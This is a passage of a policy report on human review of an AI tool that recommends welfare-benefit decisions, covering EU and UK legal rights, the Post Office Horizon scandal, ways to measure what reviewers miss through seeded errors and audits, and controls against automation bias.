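The AI Act gives applicants rights even when a person reviewed the decision. It classes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text, including three provisions that matter here:

- Article 26(11) requires the deployer to inform people that it is using such a system to make decisions about them or to help make them.
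- Article 26(6) requires the deployer to keep automatically generated logs that are under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.
- Article 86 lets an adversely affected person obtain a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It applies only where EU law does not already provide that right.

The duties in Article 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, an amending law published on 24 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind.

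The start date for Article 86 is less clear. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, a page that predates the amendment, gives 2 August 2026, and the amendment did not postpone the chapter containing that article. But the right to an explanation covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. An applicant could therefore claim an explanation now, the office could reply that its tool is not yet legally high-risk, and the amended text does not settle who is right.

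A public authority has even longer, until 2 August 2030, to comply if its system is already in use before the new start date and the design does not change significantly afterwards. A benefits office that bought its tool in 2026 might not owe applicants an explanation under the AI Act for almost four years.

Six months is also a short time to keep logs. The housing-cost error began with the March update, and the office learned about it in September. If the update took effect on 4 March and the charity called on 19 September, deleting logs after exactly six months would already have erased those for about 5,000 applications. The office should keep the evidence at least until the deadlines for appeals and legal claims have passed, then delete what it no longer needs.

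Article 85 also lets anyone complain to the national AI supervisory authority. The authority must consider the complaint when it supervises AI systems, but Article 85 does not require it to reverse the refusal. Some countries had not appointed all the necessary authorities when the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed their progress. The office's own appeal process is likely to be faster for the applicant.

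### The United Kingdom

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with new rules, which took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now take most significant decisions solely by automated means if they give the affected person information about the decision, let her respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as the health information in a disability claim.

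Since June 2026, an organisation must also make it easy for people to complain about how it handles personal data, and must acknowledge each complaint within 30 days. A complaint can help an applicant get an answer, but it does not replace an appeal against the refusal.

The UK safeguards apply when a decision involves no "meaningful human involvement", so an applicant may still have to argue about how carefully a reviewer looked at her file. The office could avoid that argument by giving every refused applicant the reasons for the refusal and a way to contact someone who can change the result, whether or not a reviewer opened the payslip.

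## How do errors go unnoticed, and how can an organisation measure what its reviewers miss?

Appeals reveal only some of an organisation's wrong decisions, and its reviewers don't know which errors they have missed. To measure these errors, the organisation has to check cases that nobody complained about and test reviewers on cases it already knows the answer to.

### How operating errors stay hidden

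Reviewers would report a crash in the benefits tool within minutes, but when the tool runs on bad data, it still produces an income total, a recommendation and a confidence score, and the screen looks normal. Suppose a large employer changes its payroll software, and the payslip column that used to show bonuses now shows holiday pay. The tool still treats the figures in that column as bonuses, so it miscalculates the income of everyone who works there. The office has no particular reason to check, because it hasn't changed anything itself.

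An update from the provider can have the same effect. Suppose the March update, which leaves out one kind of housing cost, adds 60 wrong recommendations a month to the usual 500. Even if reviewers corrected 60% of the extra errors, the office would see only 36 more overrides a month, which a manager could easily put down to chance.

Staff may also start using the tool for something the provider never tested. A team leader with a backlog might run self-employed applicants through it, when the provider tested it only on people with monthly payslips. The tool accepts the applications and may show the same high confidence for people whose income it can't calculate properly.

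Repetition can make an error harder to see. If the tool treats every back payment as regular income, a reviewer who compares today's refusal with one from last week will see that they match, so the tool seems consistent.

The office also never learns how some of its decisions turned out. An annual review may show that a family receiving a benefit earns too much to qualify, but a family wrongly refused one has no review, so the office hears nothing more unless they appeal. After a year, most of the errors it knows about could be wrong grants. A manager who relied only on those known errors would make the tool stricter, which would cause more wrong refusals.

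Sometimes a staff member notices the fault anyway and reports it. If the helpdesk closes her report as "user error" or never replies, she has little reason to report another.

### The Post Office and Horizon

Horizon, the accounting and sales system of Britain's Post Office, was ordinary software rather than AI, but it is a useful case because for years the Post Office trusted it over the people who used it.

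The Post Office began installing the Horizon accounting system in about September 1999. Subpostmasters, who ran branches under contract, could be made to pay for any losses that appeared in their accounts. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), some employees of the supplier, Fujitsu, already knew that Horizon could show losses that had never happened. Subpostmasters began complaining almost as soon as they had the system, but the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and many thousands were wrongly held responsible for losses that did not exist.

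*Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019), a High Court ruling in a case brought by about 550 subpostmasters, examined Fujitsu's internal fault records. In some records, Fujitsu blamed user error even though engineers or the Post Office's own auditors had ruled it out. In February 2006 a Fujitsu employee wrote that one problem "has been around for years" and affected a number of branches most weeks, although Fujitsu's public position was quite different.

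The Post Office's expert witness argued that a software error would probably occur so often, and in so many branches, that the Post Office would soon suspect it, and that many people were looking at the system's reports. Fraser rejected this as supposition. One fault had stayed in the system for five years, and others appeared only in unusual circumstances, such as an outage at a precise moment. The benefits office could easily make the same assumption, since 20 people look at its tool's output every day.

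In July 2016 the Post Office's chief executive, Paula Vennells, asked for a point-by-point report on a campaigner's criticisms of Horizon. A colleague ordered an urgent review, then told staff later the same day to "stand down". The emails shown to the court were heavily redacted, and no Post Office witness explained the change. That month, the board approved a strategy that called its IT not fit for purpose, while the Post Office's solicitors told the subpostmasters that investigations consistently pointed to human error or dishonesty in branches. The Law Gazette reports that Fraser compared the Post Office's denials to claiming that the earth is flat.

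The inquiry has not yet given its full account of who knew what. In July, its chair said that the remaining five volumes of his report were still some months from completion (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*). But the court's findings show that better detection alone would not have protected the subpostmasters. People had detected the faults, but the reports went to organisations that would have been at fault if the reports were true. An office can reduce this risk by sending reports about its tool to someone who neither bought it nor runs it, and by getting access to the provider's list of known faults.

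### Why the override rate shows little

The override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers change, is easy to collect because the software records every override. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* gives it and the error detection rate as examples of performance measures for oversight, but the two can give very different impressions of the same team.

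Suppose the benefits office's reviewers have a catch rate of 62% and a false override rate of 2%. Each month they correct 310 of the tool's 500 wrong recommendations and miss 190. They also wrongly override 190 of the 9,500 correct ones. As a result, 380 wrong decisions still go out, compared with 500 if nobody had reviewed anything. A manager might not notice the problem, because reviewers override 500 of the 10,000 applications. That is 5%, the same as the tool's error rate, so they appear to be changing the right number of cases.

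Three teams could all have an override rate of 5% and get very different results:

| Team | Wrong recommendations corrected | Correct recommendations spoiled | Wrong decisions sent out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who make no mistakes | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| The office's reviewers | 310 | 190 | 380 |
| Reviewers who override at random | 25 | 475 | 950 |

The manager could learn more by having someone check the overrides. In the office's case, 310 of the 500 would be right and 190 wrong, which gives the false override rate. The check wouldn't give the catch rate, because the errors that reviewers missed, also 190, are among the 9,500 recommendations they accepted.

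A sudden change in the override rate is still worth investigating. It could mean that the tool, the applicants or the reviewers have changed, though the figure can't show which.

### Sensitivity and willingness to intervene

Signal detection theory describes how people distinguish cases that need action from those that don't. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. A reviewer's catch rate and false override rate both depend on her sensitivity and her willingness to intervene. Sensitivity is how well she can tell wrong recommendations from right ones. Willingness to intervene is how little evidence of a problem she needs before she overrides a recommendation.

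*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that check recommendations, explains why a single accuracy score is not enough. The score can change because the overseer has become better at telling good work from bad or has become more suspicious. An organisation would respond to these two causes in opposite ways.

In the simplest version of the theory, each file gives the reviewer some amount of evidence against the recommendation. The amounts for right and wrong recommendations form two bell curves of equal width, with the curve for wrong ones further along the scale. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations:

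d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate)

Here z turns a percentage into the corresponding position on a standard bell curve. For the office's reviewers, z(62%) is about 0.31 and z(2%) is about −2.05, so d′ is about 2.4. For people who override at random, both rates are the same, so d′ is zero.

Suppose a manager worried about the 190 missed errors tells reviewers to override more readily. The reviewers are no better at recognising errors, so d′ stays the same. If their false override rate rises to 5%, the model predicts that they will catch about 76% of errors. They would then miss 119 wrong recommendations and override 475 correct ones, making 594 wrong decisions in total, which is more than if the office had no reviewers.

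If the reviewers instead became more cautious and their false override rate fell to 1%, they would catch fewer of the tool's errors, about 51%. But they would also make fewer wrong decisions overall. They would miss 243 errors and wrongly override 95 correct recommendations, for a total of 338 wrong decisions, 42 fewer than before.

A wrong refusal may do far more harm than a wrong grant, so the total isn't the only thing that matters. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) notes that the best point to act depends on the costs and benefits of each outcome. The office might therefore want reviewers to need less evidence to reverse a refusal than to reverse a grant. To reduce both missed errors and spoiled decisions, it has to raise reviewers' sensitivity, for example by showing them the payslip entries behind the income total. Real evidence won't follow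 two neat bell curves, so these predictions are more useful for understanding the trade-off than for setting a target.

### Seeded-error tests

The office can't calculate a catch rate from its ordinary records, because it doesn't know which accepted recommendations were wrong. Asking reviewers is unlikely to help. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw an AI coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that gave no outward sign, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault.

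A seeded-error test measures the catch rate directly. The office places recommendations it knows are wrong among a reviewer's cases and counts how many she corrects. The result depends heavily on which errors the office chooses. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), researchers inserted errors of different severity into scientific papers and had AI systems look for them, and most systems found more of the blatant errors than the subtle ones. An office could therefore get a high catch rate by planting obvious mistakes.

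It is safest to start with errors the tool has already made, taken from appeals, audits and overrides. These leave out kinds of error nobody has found yet, so the office should add some it only suspects. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an experiment with an AI reviewer of business drafts, used figures from an earlier period, figures from another company and figures with two digits swapped. At the benefits office, the equivalents might be last year's payslip, the wages of another person in the household, and a monthly income of €1,900 entered as €9,100.

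The test also needs omissions, such as a disability supplement that the tool fails to mention. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions. An office that used a second AI system to check its tool might miss omissions too.

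People may not share that blind spot. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted patient messages containing errors planted by researchers. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions, and a similar share of the factual errors. However, *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, says that omissions may be particularly hard to identify. The office can report the catch rate for omissions separately to find out whether its own reviewers miss them more often than other errors.

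#### Keeping applicants safe

A seeded recommendation must never decide a real person's application. The office can copy closed cases, change the names and other identifying details, and give each copy a false recommendation. A small test team keeps the list of these cases where reviewers can't see it. The payment and letter systems block every case on the list, and someone checks at the end of each day that no payments or letters went out for them.

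Reviewers sometimes phone applicants, so the phone number on a test file has to reach the test team rather than a stranger. Reviewing test files also takes time away from real applicants. At 15 minutes each, 100 test files take 25 hours, or 1% of the team's monthly working time.

#### Keeping the test realistic

If reviewers know which week a test is planned for, they will probably check more carefully that week, and the catch rate will look too high. The office should tell staff that it runs such tests and how it will use the results, but keep the dates and cases secret. If it tells them nothing, reviewers who discover a test by accident might reasonably think their manager was trying to trap them.

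Spreading 100 seeded errors over a month gives each reviewer five, or one every four working days. This raises the share of wrong recommendations she sees from 5% to 5.9%, which she is unlikely to notice. Five in one morning would reveal the test, as would a file number out of sequence.

Reviewers also need their normal workload during the test. In *Counting the Bandages*, the AI reviewer caught 32% of the seeded errors when it could look up one figure, 48% with three and 100% with nine. This is not direct evidence about people, but a human reviewer on an unusually quiet day can also look up more than usual.

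#### How much the result can show

If reviewers correct 62 of 100 seeded errors, their true catch rate is plausibly between about 52% and 71%. This is the 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated tests. At those rates, reviewers miss about 145 to 240 of the office's 500 wrong recommendations a month.

The calculation assumes that the 100 results are independent and that the seeded errors are representative of real ones. If half of the seeded errors concern the same kind of payslip, the true uncertainty is greater. Litvak notes that nobody knows how closely the planted errors in his own test match those in real papers. He also did not measure false alarms, and neither would a benefits office that tested only wrong recommendations. The office can estimate its false override rate by checking a random selection of its overrides.

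The test is much too small to rank individual reviewers. A reviewer who corrects three of her five seeded errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from 23% to 88%.

Planners who haven't measured their reviewers' catch rate have to assume one. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of AI-assisted checks on American food benefits, assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors that AI flags. When staff review only flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions reach the simulation's target if reviewers correct 60% of those errors, and 21 reach it if they correct all of them. The benefits office would expect to miss 100 wrong recommendations a month at a catch rate of 80%, but between 333 and 375 at the rate of Biro's physicians.

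Review can also work well. *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Errors in those notes were common, and a clinician can often check a note against her memory of the conversation. A benefits reviewer has neither advantage, so an office has good reason to run its own test before deciding how many reviewers it needs.

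### Random audits

A seeded-error test can only measure how well reviewers catch the kinds of error that the office thought to include. A random audit can find other kinds. Experienced staff take a random sample of finished cases and decide each one again from the original documents, which they should do before seeing the tool's recommendation or the reviewer's decision. Auditors can miss errors too, and if they miss a fifth of those in their sample, a true error rate of 3.8% will look like about 3%.

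An audit can find no errors even when some decisions are wrong. If 1% of the office's decisions were wrong, a random sample of 300 would still contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). Finding no errors in 300 cases is therefore consistent with an error rate of up to about 1%, or 100 wrong decisions a month. For any audit that finds no errors, dividing three by the number of cases gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

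With 380 wrong decisions in 10,000, the office would expect to find about 11 in a sample of 300. That result would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 6.5% for the error rate. The tool's own error rate of 5% lies inside that range, so one audit can't show whether the reviewers have reduced errors at all. Five monthly audits with similar results, 1,500 cases altogether, would narrow the range to about 2.9% to 4.9%. At 15 minutes per case, each monthly audit would take the equivalent of 3% of the team's review time.

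Auditors should also record whether each mistake began with the tool or the reviewer. In half of the office's 380 wrong decisions, the reviewer overrode a correct recommendation, and a better tool wouldn't prevent those mistakes.

The sample has to include both approved and refused applications. An office under pressure to save money may be tempted to audit only the benefits it approved, and one that fears complaints may audit only refusals. If the 380 wrong decisions consist of 260 wrong approvals and 120 wrong refusals, an audit of approvals alone would find none of the wrong refusals.

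A simple random sample may also contain too few refusals. If the office refuses 3,000 applications a month, a sample of 300 would include about 90 refusals, of which three or four would be wrong, hardly enough to reveal a pattern. The office could instead draw 150 grants and 150 refusals, report an error rate for each, and weight the two rates by the actual numbers of grants and refusals when it calculates the overall rate.

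### Unaided judgement and later outcomes

The office can learn whether the tool helps or hinders its reviewers by randomly assigning copies of the same files to two groups of reviewers and showing the tool's recommendations to only one group. Auditors establish the right answers separately.

The files the tool got wrong are the most useful for measuring what reviewers miss. Suppose reviewers decide 80% of these files correctly when they work alone, but only 62% when they can see the tool's recommendation. Seeing it would then lead them to make about 90 fewer corrections a month. If reviewers working alone also got only 62% right, the recommendation would probably not be the problem, and the office should look for missing documents or gaps in reviewers' knowledge of the rules.

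Reviewers who see no recommendation may need longer, so the office should record their time as well as their accuracy. It should also include files where the tool was right, because the recommendation may prevent more mistakes on those than it causes on files where the tool was wrong.

Some errors become apparent only later. An applicant's next payslip may show that an apparent pay rise was a one-off, or a tax record may contradict an income that the tool accepted. The office can check a random sample of cases against such records at a set time after the decision, perhaps six months.

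To find errors among refusals, the office may have to ask the applicants. A caller could contact 100 of them at random, check whether their circumstances match those on file, and offer to reopen the case if they don't. A mismatch doesn't always mean the original decision was wrong, because the applicant's circumstances may have changed since. The office should also count the people it couldn't reach and not assume they are like the rest, since those who have moved or lost their phone may have been hurt most by the refusal.

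### Near misses and root causes

Every wrong recommendation that a reviewer corrects is a near miss, an error that someone stopped before it did harm. The benefits office has 310 of these a month. It already stores them as overrides, so it only needs to add a short note to each saying what the tool got wrong. If 20 of the notes mention back payments, an analyst can search the 9,500 accepted recommendations for other applicants with back payments.

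Staff also need a quick way to report problems that aren't specific to one case, such as a change in how payslips look. The office should reply to each report, explaining what it found and what it changed. The person who handles the reports can track how many arrive, how long replies take and how many lead to a correction. A fall in reports may mean that there are fewer problems or that staff have given up reporting them, so the office should compare the number of reports with its audit results.

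When a serious error gets through, a root-cause review looks for the cause. The reviewer who refused the applicant with the €500 back payment never opened the payslip, and the office also found 41 similar refusals. Suppose its records show that reviewers had corrected only three other cases of this kind. They would then have caught 3 of 45, or about 7%, compared with 62% for errors in general. One person's carelessness can't explain a rate that low, so the cause is more likely to be something that all the reviewers share, such as a screen that shows the income total without the payments that make it up.

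The Post Office's lottery business had a similar problem. Its terminals ran on a separate computer system that did not send sales data to Horizon automatically. Fraser's judgment puts corrections to branch accounts for lottery sales at about £4.5 million in 2011 and less than £1 million in 2012, the year the Post Office automated the transfer. He concluded that the change remedied a deficiency in Horizon and had nothing to do with excessive carelessness by subpostmasters. Corrections had been falling since 2007, when they came to £22.8 million, so automation can't account for the whole improvement.

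The review should also examine why the office's checks did not find the fault sooner. Perhaps the audit sample contained no back payments, or a reviewer had reported the problem and nobody replied. Once the provider has corrected the income rule, the office can run the 45 old cases through the new version. If the office also changes the screen, it can add copies of a few of these cases, with the old wrong recommendation, to the next seeded-error test to see whether reviewers now notice the mistake.

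## Which controls reduce over-reliance, and at what cost?

The most dependable controls reduce the number of wrong recommendations that reach a reviewer, because they still work when the reviewer is tired or rushed. An organisation can keep a task away from the AI, improve or narrow the system, change the workflow, change the interface or train its staff, listed roughly from the least to the most dependent on a reviewer's constant attention. Safety engineers follow a similar order when they put a guard on a machine before they put up a warning sign.

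Most controls take time, and many also lead reviewers to reject good outputs. The benefits office, with a catch rate of 62% and a false override rate of 2%, sends out 380 wrong decisions a month. A control that raised the false override rate there by one point, by making reviewers more suspicious, would have to raise the catch rate by 19 points to offset this.

### Keeping a task away from the AI

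Suppose 500 of the month's applicants are self-employed, a group the provider never tested the tool on, and the tool makes the wrong recommendation for 100 of them. At their usual rates, reviewers would miss 38 of those errors and wrongly overturn eight of the 400 correct recommendations, resulting in 46 wrong decisions.

The office could have experienced staff decide these applications without the tool. They would make 25 wrong decisions if they got 95% right, but 50 if they got 90% right, in which case the office would be slightly better off keeping the tool. An unaided decision also takes 30 minutes instead of 15, so the change would use another 5% of the team's time. The office needs to know how well its staff decide these cases alone before it can tell whether removing the tool would help.

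The EDPS argues that organisations should reject problematic systems, such as emotion recognition in recruitment, however many people they assign to check the results.

### Improving or narrowing the system

Suppose the provider corrects the income rule and some other known faults, so the tool makes 400 errors a month instead of 500. If reviewers still caught 62% of errors, they would miss 152 instead of 190. To get the same result through better reviewing alone, the office would have to raise the catch rate to about 70%. But people pay less attention to a system that rarely fails. If the catch rate fell to about 52%, reviewers would miss as many errors as they did before the corrections.

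In its May 2026 checklist on human intervention, the EDPS warns against using people to make up for a bad system. If a system needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm, its design is deficient, and an organisation should not put it into production until it has properly mitigated the risks. The EDPS does not define "frequent". Staff may edit every letter a drafting tool produces, but missing a clumsy sentence does little harm. The benefits tool needs correcting in only one case in 20, but a missed error can cost a family its rent, so the warning matters more there.

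The EDPS's earlier paper on oversight gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. According to the paper, the providers assumed doctors would catch any errors, but many doctors lacked the time or understanding to challenge the system. *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary on the checklist by the law firm DLA Piper, is milder. It treats frequent correction as a possible reason to reconsider a system's design or use, and warns against making oversight a permanent workaround.

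An organisation can also stop the system from making recommendations in cases it handles badly. The EDPS suggests that a welfare system should alert a person when, for example, income records conflict with what the applicant declared. The benefits tool could do the same whenever a payslip contains a payment it can't classify. This works only for problems somebody has anticipated, because a system may misread a payment without detecting the error.

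### Sending only doubtful cases to people

The office could let the tool decide the applications with the highest confidence scores and have reviewers check only the rest. Suppose the 2,000 applications with the lowest scores contain 300 of the 500 errors. With 30 minutes for each application, reviewers might catch 90% of those errors and miss 30. No one would check the other 8,000 applications, which contain the remaining 200 errors, so the office would miss 230 errors in total, 40 more than now.

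The total number of wrong decisions would still fall, from 380 to 264, because reviewers would have far fewer correct recommendations to override by mistake. They would also have 11 minutes left for each of the other 8,000 cases. If they used that time to catch 55% of the errors there, and still wrongly overrode 2% of the correct recommendations, they would correct 110 decisions and introduce 156 new errors. That check would be worthwhile only if the errors it fixed did more harm than the ones it created. The office might therefore check the confident refusals but not the confident grants.

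The applicant with the €500 back payment would probably lose out, because the tool recommended refusing her with 91% confidence. If nobody checked confident refusals, the decision on her case would also be solely automated and subject to the legal restrictions on such decisions. The EDPS adds that when people review only a sample of outputs, applicants outside the sample may suffer errors that nobody notices, particularly if the system works badly for their group. The office would need at least a random audit of the unchecked cases.

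Reviewers may prefer to check only some of an AI's outputs. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline marks or on the AI's known weaknesses. The workshops collected opinions and did not compare how many errors each approach caught.

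### Judging before seeing the output

A reviewer who reaches her own answer first can compare it with the tool's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested this and other ways of making people think before they accept an answer, which researchers call cognitive forcing functions. They analysed the choices of 199 online participants, who looked at photos of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that tasted similar but contained less.

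A simulated AI picked out the right ingredient in 75% of the photos. In some versions, participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing versions, they either made their own choice first, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or clicked a button if they wanted to see it.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, participants followed its suggestion 64% of the time if they saw it immediately and 48% of the time in the forcing versions. They chose the right ingredient 8% and 27% of the time, respectively. Participants without any AI got 49% of the same photos right, so the forcing versions recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions. None of the three forcing versions did significantly better than the others.

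Forced thinking made almost no difference across all the photos, with participants finding the right ingredient 57% of the time, compared with 56% without it. Since they did better when the AI was wrong, they presumably did worse when it was right. The averages imply a drop from roughly 72% to 67%, though Buçinca and colleagues did not test this. If accuracy shifted by the same amounts at the benefits office, reviewers would correct 95 more wrong recommendations a month but wrongly change another 475 correct ones. Trained reviewers know the income rules better than most people know about carbohydrates, so the office's losses could be much smaller. But because its tool is right so often, even a small drop in accuracy on correct recommendations could cancel the benefit.

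Participants rated the forcing versions as more complex, and those who liked a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. An office that chose its review screen by staff preference could easily pick the worse one.

If reviewers decided every application before seeing the tool's recommendation, they would need 300,000 minutes a month, twice what the team has. Doing this only for the 3,000 applications that the tool recommends refusing would take 90,000 minutes and leave under nine minutes for each of the others. Reviewers could also infer that the tool had recommended refusal, unless the office mixed in some applications that the tool recommended granting.

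A quicker version covers only the step where the tool often goes wrong. The reviewer opens the payslip and enters the monthly income before the screen shows the tool's figure. At two minutes per check, this would take about 13% of the team's time. If she entered €1,900 and the tool then showed €2,400, she would have a specific difference to explain.

#### Delays, prompts and written reasons

A 30-second delay takes only about 3% of the team's time, but a reviewer can spend it looking at her phone. Participants in the meal experiment saw a message that the AI was processing the image, but office staff would soon realise that the delay was artificial and might resent it.

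Judging first is harder when the AI writes a whole document, because the reviewer would have to write her own version. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes an online experiment with 214 people that tested prompts for this situation. Participants reviewed five AI-written documents, such as a news summary and a set of meeting minutes, along with the plan the AI had followed for each. The researchers planted a fault in three of the plans: a wrong step, a missing step or several irrelevant ones.

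One prompt asked participants to choose a step and identify what the AI had assumed. Another asked which step mattered most and what would happen if it failed or changed. Before and after answering, participants judged whether the document was ready.

For a refusal letter, the first kind of prompt might ask what the tool assumed about the €500 payment. This seems better than asking "Are you sure?" because it directs the reviewer to a fact she can look up. But the prompts had no right or wrong answers, and participants could choose from a list. A reviewer who saw the same list 25 times a day might start clicking the first option.

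The office could ask for written reasons instead. DLA Piper warns that requiring more justification for disagreement than for agreement can turn a tool that supports decisions into one that effectively makes them. Requiring one sentence for every refusal as well would remove much of that imbalance and, at a minute each, take 2% of the team's time.

### Adding a second reviewer

If one reviewer catches 62% of the 500 errors, she misses 190. A second, equally good reviewer whose mistakes are independent of hers would catch 62% of those, leaving about 72 (500 × 0.38²). But if the second reviewer sees that the first has approved the case and catches only 20% of the remaining errors, 152 get through. That is more than twice as many, although the office pays for the same number of reviews.

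The European Data Protection Supervisor distinguishes between parallel and sequential checks by two people. In a parallel check, neither person knows what the other decided. A sequential check lets the second person reflect on the first decision, but that decision may influence her.

Two independent reviewers can still make more wrong decisions than one if either can override the tool alone. Each wrongly overrides 2% of the correct recommendations, and because they usually pick different ones, together they wrongly override about 376. With the 72 errors they miss, that makes 448 wrong decisions, compared with 380 for a single reviewer.

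The office therefore needs a rule for disagreements. The checklist recommends documenting a tie-breaker and escalating to senior management where necessary. The two reviewers would disagree on about 608 cases a month. If a third person decided 90% of those correctly, the number of wrong decisions would fall to about 137. That is a large improvement, but the second and third reviews would take about 159,000 minutes a month and require 21 more reviewers. The office could limit these reviews to refusals or other decisions that are hard to reverse.

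Experimental evidence on pairs is less encouraging than the calculation. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a simulated flight task in which 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. An automated aid failed to announce six events and gave six instructions that contradicted the other instruments, which participants knew were always accurate. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the events and followed 3.25 of the wrong instructions. Having a second person made no significant difference to either number.

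Only the pilot in each pair could press the buttons, however, and the co-pilot had 75 multiplication problems to work through at the same time. The result is therefore a better guide to what happens when an organisation asks a busy colleague to monitor the work than to how two independent reviewers would perform.

### Keeping reviewers alert

The checklist recommends a maximum workload for each shift. At the benefits office, a limit of 25 applications per reviewer per day gives reviewers the 15 minutes they need to check each one properly. If 11,000 applications arrived one month, 1,000 would have to wait. Without a limit, reviewers would have less than 14 minutes for each, and nobody outside the team might notice that the checks had become less thorough. A backlog also harms applicants, but managers can see it.

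The EDPS also recommends cool-down periods after high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions. Ten minutes a day for each reviewer would take under 3% of the team's time. It recommends rotating staff between tasks so that they don't get used to approving the same kind of case. Rotation could also weaken reviewers' expertise, which is harder to measure than lost time. A reviewer who moves to housing claims every few weeks may never learn to recognise an odd payslip. The EDPS gives reasons for these measures but no experimental results, so an office can't know in advance how many errors they would prevent.

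Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert. Airport security uses threat image projection, which inserts images of fictional weapons or other threats into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments. According to the EDPS, screeners learn immediately whether they found or missed each one. The benefits office could do the same with copies of old cases, using the safeguards that a seeded-error test needs to keep the copies away from real applicants.

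Planting one error per reviewer per day would take 4% of the team's time and raise the share of recommendations each reviewer sees that are wrong from 5% to nearly 9%. Reviewers might then become too suspicious of genuine recommendations. Experience at airports is only indirect evidence that planted errors would work in an office, because an X-ray screener looks for a visible object, while a benefits reviewer may have to notice that a supplement is missing.

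### Confidence scores and explanations

An accurate confidence score can help a reviewer decide where to spend her time. If the tool is 91% confident, about nine in every 100 such recommendations should be wrong. That is nearly twice its average error rate of 5%, so the reviewer of the refused application should have taken extra care, but she may well have found 91% reassuring. The office could make the comparison easier by showing how often recommendations with that score were wrong in past audits.

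The checklist recommends displaying confidence scores, but the meal experiment gives little support for relying on them. One version told participants how confident the AI was whenever it was uncertain, and its results did not differ significantly from those of showing the explanation alone.

Explanations have also had mixed results. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written cases. Their choices became significantly less accurate when they saw a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation. The EDPS also cites Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), who found that well-designed explanations can reduce over-reliance, especially when the task is difficult, the explanation is simple and people have something to gain from a correct answer.

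Vasconcelos and colleagues see over-reliance as partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. This helps to reconcile the results, because an explanation can be easy to understand but hard to check, as fluent paragraphs often are. A line showing "wages €1,900 + back payment €500 = €2,400", with a link to the payslip, shows the reviewer where the mistake is.

This kind of explanation depends on how the system reaches its answer. The EDPS notes that many experts recommend simple models, such as sets of rules, for high-stakes decisions, because people can follow each step. A simple model may be less accurate, which would send more wrong recommendations to the organisation's reviewers.

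### Training with real failures

Training helps most when people practise on the system's actual mistakes. The EDPS recommends showing staff examples of wrong recommendations and teaching them how to respond. It cites research in which exposure to failures during training reduced automation bias.

Skitka's experiment compared three kinds of training. One group learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the other instruments, and a second learned that they must. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Participants in the first group followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions, and those in the second followed 3.31. Those in the third followed 2.59, significantly fewer than in either of the other groups. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid made no difference.

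Even the best-trained group followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions, and none of the training reduced omissions. The participants were students in a short session, so the experiment can't show how long the benefit would last. The later trial with physicians who had AI training also suggests that much over-reliance remains after training.

A day's training for all 20 reviewers would take 5% of one month's review time. The training could mix the 41 refusals the office reopened after the back-payment error with cases in which the tool handled a back payment correctly. Practising only on failures could teach reviewers to override the tool in every case with a back payment. The office would also need to update the training when the tool changes, because reviewers who have learned to look for an old fault may miss a new one.

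The office will probably reduce omissions more by changing the task than by repeating the warning. A list of supplements that the reviewer must consider for every disability claim prompts her when the tool doesn't. The list should be short because it takes time even on claims where the tool was right, and she could tick the boxes without looking.

### Making reviewers answer for their decisions

People may check more carefully if they expect to explain their decisions, but the effect depends on what they have to explain. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found less automation bias among participants held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A manager who holds reviewers accountable only for their speed can't expect the same benefit.

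In another experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students used a decision aid to identify targets in a simulated combat task. Students whose aid was 60% reliable made more errors than those whose aid was 80% reliable. This difference disappeared among students who were accountable for their performance.

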